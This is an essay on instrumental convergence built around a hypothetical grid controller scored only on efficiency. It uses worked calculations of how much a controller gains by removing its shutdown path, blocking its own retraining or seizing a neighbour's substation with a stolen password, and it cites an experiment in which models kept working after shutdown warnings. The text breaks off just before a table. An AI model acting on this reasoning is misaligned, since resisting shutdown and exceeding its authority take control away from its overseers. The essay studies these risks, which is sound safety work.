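# Instrumental convergence in a power-grid controller that optimises only efficiency

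## The grid controller and the question

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, such as a person, a company, or perhaps a machine. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with a final goal. Survival and resources are the usual examples of shared instrumental goals. A share-trading program and a warehouse robot have little in common, but neither can do anything more once someone switches it off, and either can usually do more with more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012.

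Suppose a company trains an AI system to run an electricity grid and scores it only on efficiency, meaning how cheaply or with how little loss the grid delivers power. The score doesn't reward the system for staying on, controlling more equipment or obeying anyone. Would the system still tend to take over more infrastructure and remove the ways of switching it off?

The efficiency-only controller is hypothetical, and the AI that grid companies use in their control rooms in 2026 mostly advises people. But the answer depends on practical details, such as who can override what and how well the grid runs when the software stops, so it helps to begin with how real grids work.

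### How a grid runs

Operators have to keep the power going into a grid exactly equal to the power coming out at every moment, as the MIT engineer Priya Donti explained to Zewe (2026) in *3 Questions*. They don't know in advance how much customers will use, wind and sunshine vary, and the lines lose some power as heat. When supply falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can turn a local failure into a large blackout.

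Balancing is mostly scheduling. Operators decide ahead of time which power stations will run, then adjust their output through the day as demand changes. Engineers call the underlying calculation optimal power flow. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes it as setting each generator's output to minimise total operating cost while the flows obey the laws of physics and every piece of equipment stays within its limits.

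Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts. A distant hydroelectric plant can supply up to 800 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant in the city can supply up to 1,000 at $50. The cheapest plan takes 800 megawatts from the hydro plant and 200 from the gas plant, which costs $26,000 an hour. If the line from the hydro plant can carry only 600 megawatts, the gas plant has to supply 400, and the bill rises by $6,000 an hour to $32,000. Operators can't choose another route for the surplus, because electricity divides itself among the available lines according to physics. They steer it indirectly, by changing which generators run or by opening and closing switches. *AI for the Grid*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of this congestion in the United States at over $20 billion a year.

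Operators also pay for capacity that they hope not to use. Before settling on a plan, they run a contingency analysis, which Coad (2026) describes in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* as a check that the grid can stay stable when one component, such as a generator or a line, goes offline. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines and can overload them. In an example from Jin and colleagues, which uses a standard test network with 118 nodes, losing one line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their rated capacity. In the invented city, the gas plant runs at 400 megawatts and keeps another 600 in reserve, exactly enough to prevent a blackout if the hydro line fails. That reserve costs money to keep ready and produces nothing on an ordinary day.

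A protective relay measures current and voltage at a line or transformer and trips a circuit breaker when the readings look like a fault. It acts within a fraction of a second, using local measurements and no signal from the control room. Control-room software therefore does not control most emergency disconnections, and designers can use this separation as a safeguard. The separation depends on how the relays are installed, though, because many modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network.

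### What the hypothetical controller sees, sets and earns

The hypothetical controller receives the same information as a control room: voltages, flows on the lines, the position of each breaker, the output of each power station, fuel prices and weather forecasts. It can set generator output, battery charging and some of the switches. A controller's scope of control is the equipment and decisions it can set directly. At the start, this controller's scope covers one region's generators and batteries. It doesn't cover the gas pipelines, the neighbouring grid, the relays or the company's rules about who may overrule it.

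Every hour the controller receives a number called a reward. In the invented city, where demand is fixed and always met, the reward can be the negative of the hourly cost, so it is −32,000 with the line limit in place and −26,000 without it. If the controller could save money by cutting customers off, the formula would have to account for that, and efficiency objectives differ a good deal in how they do. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state of the grid, such as starting the gas plant if wind output drops by 200 megawatts. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, adjusting the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Although the reward shapes the policy during training, the finished system doesn't necessarily have reward, or efficiency, as its final goal.

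The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states, such as "demand 1,000 megawatts, hydro line in service, gas plant at 400";
- a set of actions, such as "raise the gas plant to 500";
- for each state and action, the chances of arriving at each possible next state, including the small chance that the hydro line fails;
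- a reward for each state and action.

"Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as how long a power station has been warming up. The state can also include whether the controller itself is on. Someone switching the controller off is then an ordinary event in the model, and we can calculate how it affects the score.

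One more number says how much the future counts. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks each later reward by one more multiplication. The controller's total score from now on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is this hour's reward, r₁ the next hour's, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a dollar saved at the same time tomorrow counts for about 8 cents today. With γ at 0.99 it counts for 79 cents, and a dollar saved a week from now still counts for 18.

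The discount factor γ determines which investments are worth making. Suppose the controller can pay once to remove the limit on the hydro line and save $6,000 an hour indefinitely, starting in the next hour. The savings are worth 6,000 × γ/(1 − γ), which is $54,000 at γ = 0.9 and $594,000 at γ = 0.99. An upgrade that costs $100,000 is therefore worth buying only for the second controller, although both run the same grid on the same reward. The same arithmetic applies whether the controller buys copper or authority over a neighbour's batteries, so a controller with a low γ has little reason to acquire anything that pays off slowly.

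People need a shutdown path for such a system, meaning a way to switch the controller off or take away its authority, such as a physical switch, a manual mode in the control room, or an order from a regulator. What happens next depends on the fallback, which is whatever runs the grid once the controller is off, such as human operators or the older software they used before. Engineers already plan for this with AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), says that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need designs with a fallback and manual conditions, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation.

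A shutdown path can work perfectly and still be hard to use. The shutdown cost is what the people responsible for the grid lose by switching the controller off. If running the invented city costs $34,000 an hour with the fallback and $32,000 with the controller, the shutdown cost is $48,000 a day, which a company with any doubt about its controller can afford. Ten years later, the same company may have retired the old software, lost the staff who knew how to run the grid by hand, and connected half a million home batteries that no human team could coordinate. Switching the controller off could then cause blackouts, so nobody dares to do it even though the switch still works. This condition, in which so much of the grid's operation runs through the controller that the shutdown cost is very high, can be called operational entanglement, though engineers have no established term for it.

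The harm from shutting down the controller falls on people, and it is separate from any loss in the controller's own score. A company can gradually create operational entanglement through its own decisions about staff and budgets, even if the controller only sets generator output.

### AI in control rooms in 2026

GridMind, from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, is one of the better documented systems. It uses large language models to let engineers run grid studies in ordinary language. One agent handles optimal power flow and another handles contingency analysis, while a planner and a coordinator divide the work. The language models pass every calculation to conventional solver software and then explain the result.

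Jin and colleagues call GridMind an early prototype, and they tried it on standard test networks, not on a live grid. Every language model they used solved the power-flow problem on the 118-node network. The models also had to name the five lines whose loss would do the most damage, a harder task with no reference answer. Five of the six gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and 165%. One sample run in the paper also shows why somebody has to read the output. GridMind reported demand of 4,242 megawatts on the test network but generation of only 3,868, although generation has to cover both demand and losses. It flagged the gap, suggested a reporting mismatch as the likely cause and recommended some checks, but still rated the convergence quality as good.

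None of this could have hurt anyone, because GridMind's tools only load a test case, change the load at a node, report the status and simulate outages, and none of them opens a breaker. Argonne National Laboratory's feature article *GridMind* calls the agent a "reasoning co-pilot", and Kibaek Kim, one of its developers, says there that it "doesn't replace operators; it empowers them."

GridMind is part of the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported nearly 300 awards the following July, several of them for work on the grid. A team led by Arizona State University will build an AI that assesses stresses such as extreme weather and offers solutions to grid operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that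 wants to build AI* (2026). The largest grid project is probably GridFM, a model that imitates slow grid simulations at high speed. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives its target as a billion scenarios in 24 hours. In *The Genesis Mission*, an interview with Power Magazine, the programme's director, Dario Gil, described a study of the Texas grid that would need about 10 billion simulations, which would take 20 years of computing by conventional methods but two months with GridFM. GridFM is a planning tool that helps people decide where to connect a data centre, and it does not control the grid.

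The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* comes closer to the thought experiment. It proposes using deep learning and reinforcement learning for grid planning, operations and security, and aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. A controller scored on cost but not reliability would have an efficiency-only objective, though nobody at the department has proposed one.

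Some AI is already in daily use on power grids. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, began a pilot of a tool that checks maintenance requests, since taking any line or power station out of service for repairs changes what the rest of the grid can do. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, promised that "operators will retain final decision authority". The tool is now in production, and Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and that human reviewers still decide. Khuhro is an executive at the company that sells the tool, which is a reason to be cautious about the praise, but a vendor would have no obvious reason to understate how much its product does alone. Some of the tool's agents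 are "autonomous" in the sense that an event on the grid can start them without anyone's request, but their output is analysis and alerts. In Texas, too, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning in real-time operations as a source of insights and recommendations for the operators.

Some AI on the grid already acts without human approval, in small ways. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, notes that some local controllers in industrial plants run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding equipment in a safe state. Virtual power plants, which pool home batteries, car chargers and thermostats and run them as one power station, coordinate thousands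 or even millions of devices in real time, too many for anyone to approve each adjustment. Much older software, which uses no machine learning, has for decades corrected the output of power stations every few seconds to hold the frequency steady.

| System | What it does | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Runs and explains grid studies on test networks | The engineer who asked |
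| GridFM | Simulates scenarios for grid expansion | Human planners |
| California's outage-review agents | Check maintenance requests, raise alerts | Human reviewers |
| Small models in local controllers | Balance loads, hold a safe state | The device itself |
| Virtual power plants | Coordinate many small devices | The software, within set limits |
| Protective relays (no AI needed) | Disconnect faulty equipment | The relay itself |

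Autonomy on the grid is old and common, but narrow. Each device or program that acts alone does one job within fixed limits, and the systems with a broad view of the grid only recommend actions. The efficiency-only controller would combine that broad view with the power to act, which no system in the table does.

The gap could close, although CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which only 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations, and operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. But Stewart and colleagues note that AI is not widely regulated in the electricity sector, so the advisory limit rests largely on the companies' own caution. There is also pressure to automate. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes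 to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) questioned 15 operators in the Nordic countries, a very small sample, who regarded automation as essential to an increasingly volatile system but worried about its reliability and the skills it would demand.

### Four questions

"Would the controller seize the grid?" runs together several things that can have different answers. It is easier to ask:

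1. Would more control and fewer shutdown paths raise the controller's score?
2. Can the controller bring them about?
3. Would training produce a system that does so?
4. How far would it go?

The question about the score is about incentives. A controller has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the score, whether or not the controller ever does it. This can be worked out on paper from the reward, the discount factor and the chances of moving from state to state. In the invented city, authority over the hydro line's limit is worth up to $6,000 an hour, so the controller has an incentive to get it. Whether it also has an incentive to disable the off switch depends on details not specified in the example, mainly how the score treats the hours after a shutdown.

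What a controller can do depends on how it is built. GridMind couldn't take over a substation, even if that would raise its score, because no sequence of its tools would allow it. A controller that sets real generators could do more. Even without a command that disables manual mode, it could run the lines so close to their limits that no human crew would want to take over. If it can also write messages to the staff, it can recommend that they retire the fallback.

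A controller's disposition is what it tends to do after training. A trained controller can miss a strategy that, in theory, would clearly serve its objective. If nobody switched it off during training, the training process had no occasion to reward it for avoiding shutdown, and what it would do if someone tried to switch it off is an open question that needs evidence. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of AI systems, including controllers trained on simulated grids.

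The controller's incentive to expand can run out. Once the hydro line can carry 800 megawatts, the plant's full output, a bigger line saves nothing. A controller that stops there has expanded its scope of control by one line. In the alarming scenario, it would have to keep gaining as it expanded from the line to the neighbouring grid to the gas pipelines, and the gains from each step would have to outweigh the losses.

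## The instrumental convergence argument, premise by premise

### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The argument that a machine with a modest job would resist shutdown and gather resources began with a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) predicted that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He reasoned that the robot can't play chess when it is off, so it would give a very low rating to any action that lets someone turn it off.

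In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced each prediction to a single conditional, which is easy to apply to the grid. If a controller's goal is cheap power and it can't make power cheaper when it is off, it should try to stay on. If more equipment would help it make power cheaper, it should try to get more. Conditionals of the same form cover keeping its present goal, making copies of itself and improving its algorithms. Omohundro thinks they hold for almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off.

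Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives in *The basic AI drives*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Nobody would say that adults have a drive to file tax returns, but most have good reason to, because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly anything else they want.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making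 the grid controller more intelligent wouldn't by itself give it any final goal besides efficiency.

### The argument applied to the grid

Suppose a neighbouring company owns a substation near the end of the invented city's hydro line. Opening one switch there would shift some power onto other lines and let the city take 700 megawatts of hydro power instead of 600. That would replace 100 megawatts of gas power at $50 per megawatt-hour with hydro power at $20, saving $3,000 an hour. The switch is outside the controller's scope. The controller could ask the neighbour to open it, offer a contract, or use a password it found in an old maintenance file.

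The argument that it would try to control the switch, and would also resist shutdown, needs six premises:

1. The controller has one final goal, which is to keep the cost of running the grid as low as possible from now on.
2. The grid will cost less if the controller stays on than if the fallback takes over.
3. The grid will cost less if the controller's scope of control grows.
4. The controller can work out both of these facts, and some of its possible actions would help it stay on or expand.
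5. Some of those actions save more than they cost, and no available alternative saves more.
6. The controller takes whichever available action best serves its final goal.

It follows that the controller will act to stay on and to expand. None of the premises involves fear, a wish to live, or a reward for survival. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The article calls the robot's incentive to disable its off switch "a logical consequence" of the fact that a dead robot can't fetch anything.

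Self-preservation can have other sources, though. Training might have rewarded it, for instance if the engineers gave the controller a bonus for every hour online. They could also reward it by accident. If simulated shutdowns ended some training runs early, and each remaining hour would have earned a positive reward, training would reinforce any behaviour that happened to prevent shutdowns. A system built from a language model might also have picked up self-preservation from human writing, which contains many people and fictional robots who don't want to die.

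These cases can look identical from the control room, but the controllers may behave differently once survival stops serving the goal. Suppose the company offers to replace the controller, which runs the city for $32,000 an hour, with a newer one that would run it for $31,000. A controller that values its survival only as a means to a cheap grid has reason to hand over at once. One with a trained habit of preventing shutdown might resist anyway. One that imitates human writing might do either, depending on whether the situation resembles a story about a loyal servant or a machine fighting for its life. Only the first controller fits Bostrom's thesis, so evidence that an AI system resists shutdown isn't automatically evidence for instrumental convergence.

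### Useful, pursued, pursued at any price

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
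- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad points out that most people pursue money, few rob banks for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Each step from one to the next needs its own argument. All three claims concern many agents, but the thought experiment concerns one controller with a known goal, so it needs only a version of each claim that applies to that controller.

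| Conclusion about the controller | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Control of the neighbour's switch would cut costs | Goal Realization, for this goal and this switch |
| The controller would try to get control of the switch | Goal Pursuit |
| The controller would disable manual mode | Goal Pursuit, even against the operators' wishes |
| The controller would permanently disempower people | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

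The $3,000 an hour settles only the first row. The controller might still leave the switch alone because asking for it would take too long, or because the neighbour would retaliate by raising its prices. Even if the controller did take over the switch, that would show very little about the last row, since a company that buys one more substation doesn't usually go on to seek control of everything else.

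### Whether staying on and expanding would help

One premise is that the grid does better with the controller on. In the invented city, this is true if the alternative is the fallback, which costs $34,000 an hour, but false if the alternative is the more efficient successor. The premise also depends on exactly what the controller's goal is. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to win games, it has to play, but if its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can simply raise the number. Likewise, if a grid controller's final goal were a high number in its own register, a better successor would give it no reason to step aside, because its goal would not include how well the grid ran.

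Bostrom also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A controller whose goal covered only the present hour would have no reason to preserve itself for tomorrow. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Running a grid cheaply is an ongoing task, but an impatient controller could still treat each hour as a separate job, much like the milk delivery.

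The premise that a larger scope of control would help is true for the substation, but becomes less plausible with further expansion. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with self-replicating spacecraft, which would need almost no extra resources to reach the next star system. He says that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, and that the same may hold for agents with equally powerful competitors. A grid controller in 2026 has neighbours, regulators and a budget. Its score also counts money, so the price of any new line it has to pay for is deducted from that score.

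A loss restrains the controller only if its objective includes that loss. When the controller uses a stolen password to open a neighbouring grid operator's switch, the operator loses authority over its own equipment, but the efficiency-only objective doesn't include that loss. The controller might therefore decline to buy a substation for $100 million but take control of it if it can do so for free.

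Bostrom argues that an agent with a limited goal might still keep using resources after reaching it. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking doesn't set back any of its goals and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. A controller that had cut costs to the physical minimum could likewise keep buying sensors to confirm that it had. However, the argument requires that using the extra resources not set back the agent's own goal, and buying sensors would raise the controller's costs.

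### Whether the benefits justify the pursuit

Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what one would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get anything with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. The drawbacks for the controller are easier to identify because we know what its score counts. A failed break-in at the substation could lead the company to switch it off, and it would then lose all its future savings for the sake of $3,000 an hour.

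Sharadin raises a more unusual objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. One proposal is to compare the action with doing nothing. Sharadin then imagines a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, so on this proposal it doesn't promote the applicant's goal, even though it is the only way to get the job.

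Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs, so that an action promotes a goal only relative to some other action. This changes what the convergence argument can prove. For almost any goal, extreme resources are more useful than none, but that matters only if an agent has to choose between the two. The worrying claim, that extreme resources are more useful than moderate ones, is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin adds that people could give AI systems easy access to moderate resources, so that they rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none.

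Controlling the switch at the neighbour's substation may be much better than having no use of it, but no better than a contract under which the neighbour opens it on request. If the contract is cheap and reliable, the controller has no efficiency reason to prefer a takeover.

However, "as cheap as possible" comes in degrees, unlike wanting one stick of gum, and every extra dollar saved is an improvement. Sharadin also considers accounts on which goals can succeed by degrees, and argues that they don't establish the frightening conclusion for almost all goals either. That may be right, but the thought experiment only needs the conclusion to hold for one goal. More control will sometimes serve an efficiency goal better than moderate control, depending on lines, fuel and contracts.

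Sharadin's point also helps less with shutdown than with expansion. There are many levels of control between one region and the whole continent, but shutdown is much closer to a choice between on and off. A company can add intermediate options, such as manual mode for one district, but an emergency switch is meant to turn off the whole system.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow also asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and gives a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. Each outcome's value has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the others. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected value. If survival and resources are useful for most goals, Sia should tend to favour them even under these assumptions.

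In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each have a guaranteed outcome and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss's expected value is the average of two random values, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less often the highest. If the values follow a bell curve, the coin toss is the best action about 30% of the time, and each guaranteed action about 35%.

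She also leans towards keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose between *a* and *b*, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose *a*. Changing is best only if she prefers *a* with the new desires to both *a* and *b* with the old ones. If her values for these three outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, she keeps her desires two times in three.

Finally, Sia leans towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for five days and can take only one. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite of the five, so 80% of the time she waits.

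Gallow argues that this does not imply a general bias towards survival, even though a dead agent has no further choices. In Gallow's counterexample, a game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Pulling the trigger opens up more possible futures than the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to prefer pulling it. The bias against chance does not make her favour survival either, because the world may be more predictable without a strange and disruptive agent in it. Gallow also finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking.

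The case shows that keeping choices open and staying alive can conflict, but in its game the safe option ends the choices. With an off switch, staying on usually keeps more choices open. A controller that stays on can still run the grid in many ways or switch itself off later, whereas one that is off can do nothing until someone turns it back on. Convergence on a first step is also possible even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans, because most of the plans she might like best could begin with getting some money. The power-seeking theorems develop this kind of reasoning about options.

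For the grid, the more important limit of Gallow's argument is that it relies on randomly chosen desires. Gallow told readers who objected to a draft that they should challenge how he assigns probabilities to desires. Nobody would choose a controller's goal at random. An efficiency goal ranks outcomes by cost, so staying on is better than shutdown whenever it leads to a cheaper grid. Gallow has a strong case that rationality alone doesn't produce a wish to survive, but the argument about the controller assumes both rationality and a particular goal.

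### Whether the controller would protect its goal

A controller might resist shutdown because people often switch a system off to change it. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A controller can treat an overnight restart as harmless, since the same program will return with the same goal. But if engineers retrain it overnight, the program that returns may have a different goal.

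Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it can't fail in this way with respect to that goal. It might have dropped the goal for bad reasons, but that would be a mistake about which ends to have, and the convergence thesis is about means. Their objection applies only to goal preservation, so it leaves survival and resource acquisition on Bostrom's list.

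The best reply changes the question from what rationality forbids to how the agent chooses. Suppose engineers plan to retrain the controller tonight so that it also counts blackouts. The new version will keep more power stations in reserve and spend an extra $1,000 an hour. This afternoon the controller still compares actions by cost alone. If it allows the retraining, tomorrow's bill will be $24,000 higher. If it can block the retraining for less than that, blocking is the cheaper action. One reader who replied to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong wrote this kind of preference as

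E[Σₜ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t, and Vₜ₀ is the value that the agent's *present* standard gives to that state. The agent adds up those values over time and takes the average over what might happen. The present standard judges every later state, including the states in which the agent has a different one.

An engineer could instead build a controller that judges each day by whatever standard it will have on that day. It wouldn't count the extra $24,000 against tonight's retraining. So Southan and colleagues may well be right that rationality doesn't require goal protection. But ordinary forward planning is likely to lead to goal protection, and a grid controller has to plan ahead.

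### When an agent has several goals

Thorstad's main objection is that agents usually have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him with many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An artificial agent might likewise find power very useful but refuse to seek it if doing so would ruin everything else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same reasoning to survival, which may help an agent with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. To predict that the agent will avoid shutdown, we need to know all its goals and how much each one counts.

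This is a strong objection to the general thesis, but it gives almost no reassurance about the controller in the thought experiment. That controller has only one goal, so it has no scruples about the stolen password. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect an agent to care so little about human disempowerment that it would accept it in pursuit of its goals, but the thought experiment stipulates this indifference. If disempowering people saved one dollar after all costs, the controller would have an incentive to do it.

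Taking over the world might not save the controller any money. The controller depends on repair crews, fuel suppliers and chip makers, and a conflict with them would be expensive. Removing the hydro line's limit saves at most $6,000 an hour, no matter how much power over people the controller gains. To save more, it would have to push down fuel prices, change what customers use, or take over other grids, and each of these would create new opponents and another chance of losing everything. Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of restraint. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop when the benefit ends, perhaps because robots have replaced the repair crews. For a controller with today's tools, though, taking over a substation looks much more profitable than taking over the world.

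The objection applies again because training a controller on an efficiency-only score needn't give it only one goal. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. A grid controller might similarly learn to keep a certain meter reading low because a low reading always went with a low bill during training. It might acquire several such goals, or nothing that counts as a goal.

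### Whether a language model would hold so bare a goal

Thorstad's doubts are strongest about systems built from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has described a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave a version of this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that the purpose of curing cancer is to save lives and reduce suffering. Someone who tells such a model to "run the grid efficiently" doesn't have to add that it shouldn't hack the neighbours, because the model already has a detailed representation of what people mean by the request.

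A model's polite answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would operate real switches. A model can describe human values accurately without acting on them, and in one shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses, three leading models usually kept working after a warning that the next step would turn them off. Long training on an efficiency score could also weaken any scruples the model started with. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody can just assume efficiency is the controller's only goal. A model that has learned from human writing probably starts with many competing tendencies, and training for efficiency would have to override them.

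This doubt is a problem for the whole argument, because the argument also requires the controller to understand its situation. A small program trained from scratch on a simulated grid could plausibly have no goal but reducing cost, in whatever sense it has goals. But it would know only voltages, flows and fuel prices. It wouldn't know that managers were discussing a shutdown, or that an old file contained a password. A language model could know all of that, but it would have learned it from the same human writing that makes a bare efficiency goal less likely.

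Engineers could write the cost formula by hand and connect it to a planning program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions, using a broad learned model of the grid, the company and the people in it. Ordinary power-flow software already minimises only cost, and it is safe partly because it models generators and lines but not managers. Adding managers to the model could improve its forecasts, since their decisions affect the grid, but it would also let the search find plans that work by influencing the managers.

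## What different efficiency objectives reward

Two controllers that optimise only efficiency can have opposite incentives about the off switch because of a single line in the scoring formula, the one that determines what happens to the score after a shutdown. Whether the formula counts money or lost power can also change which equipment is worth taking over.

### What staying on is worth

Suppose the controller scores 1 unit more in each period than whatever would follow a shutdown, and that after each period someone switches it off for good with probability h. In the invented city, a period is an hour and a unit is $2,000, the difference between the hourly cost under the fallback ($34,000) and under the controller ($32,000).

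Call the expected discounted total of this advantage V. The controller gets 1 unit now. With probability 1 − h it is still on in the next period and in the same position as before, which is worth V then and γV now. So

V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, V is 50.25. If nobody can switch the controller off, h is zero and V rises to 100. Removing the shutdown path is therefore worth 49.75 units, or about $99,500. With γ = 0.5, the same change raises V from 1.98 to 2, a gain of about 0.02 units, or $40. With γ = 0, there is no gain, because the controller counts only the present hour.

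These figures exclude the risk of failure and any score lost in making the attempt. Suppose the attempt itself doesn't lower the score, but a failed one gets the controller switched off at once. With γ = 0.99, trying would raise the expected score as long as the chance of failure was below about 50%. With γ = 0.5, the chance of failure would have to be below 1%.

The incentive also depends on how likely a shutdown is. A 1% chance every hour is very high, since it means the company shuts the controller down after about four days on average. If the average were a year, removing the path would be worth only about $2,200 at γ = 0.99. But a γ of 0.99 per hour discounts the future very steeply. At γ = 0.9999, a dollar saved a year from now still counts for 42 cents, and removing the path is worth about $10.7 million with the same one-year average.

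A controller that calculates all this must use its own estimate of h, which may be wrong. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it is following falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. All its evidence comes from periods it survived. It can still believe that some action it hasn't taken would kill it.

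Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, but a controller that learned only from its own record could make a similar mistake. After ten years without a shutdown, it would estimate little gain from removing the path. A controller that could read the company's emails might estimate h differently.

### Four ways to score a shutdown

The advantage of staying on, assumed so far, depends on what the score counts once the controller is off. Engineers could reasonably define this in at least four ways.

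**Continued scoring** counts the grid's costs against the controller whether the controller or the fallback is running it. The controller scores −32,000 an hour while it is on and −34,000 an hour once the fallback takes over. This is the most natural reading of "keep the grid cheap", and it makes the incentive to avoid shutdown depend on the fallback's costs. If the fallback also ran the city for $32,000 an hour, staying on would have no advantage in any hour, and removing the shutdown path would be worth nothing at any γ. If the fallback cost less than that, the controller would have an incentive to hand over the grid.

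Under **savings that stop**, the controller gets a positive reward for each hour's savings and nothing after a shutdown. The benchmark is the $50,000 an hour it would cost to run the city on gas alone. Against that, the controller scores 18,000 an hour until someone switches it off. Even an excellent fallback makes no difference, because the score doesn't include what the fallback does.

Under **costs that stop**, the controller scores −32,000 for each hour it is on and, again, zero after it shuts down. Each additional hour lowers the total, so shutting down immediately gives the best possible score.

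A controller that optimises **one hour at a time** chooses each action only by the current hour's cost, as if γ were zero, so a shutdown tomorrow doesn't affect its choice.

With h = 0.01, and γ = 0.99 for every rule except the last, removing the shutdown path changes the score as follows:

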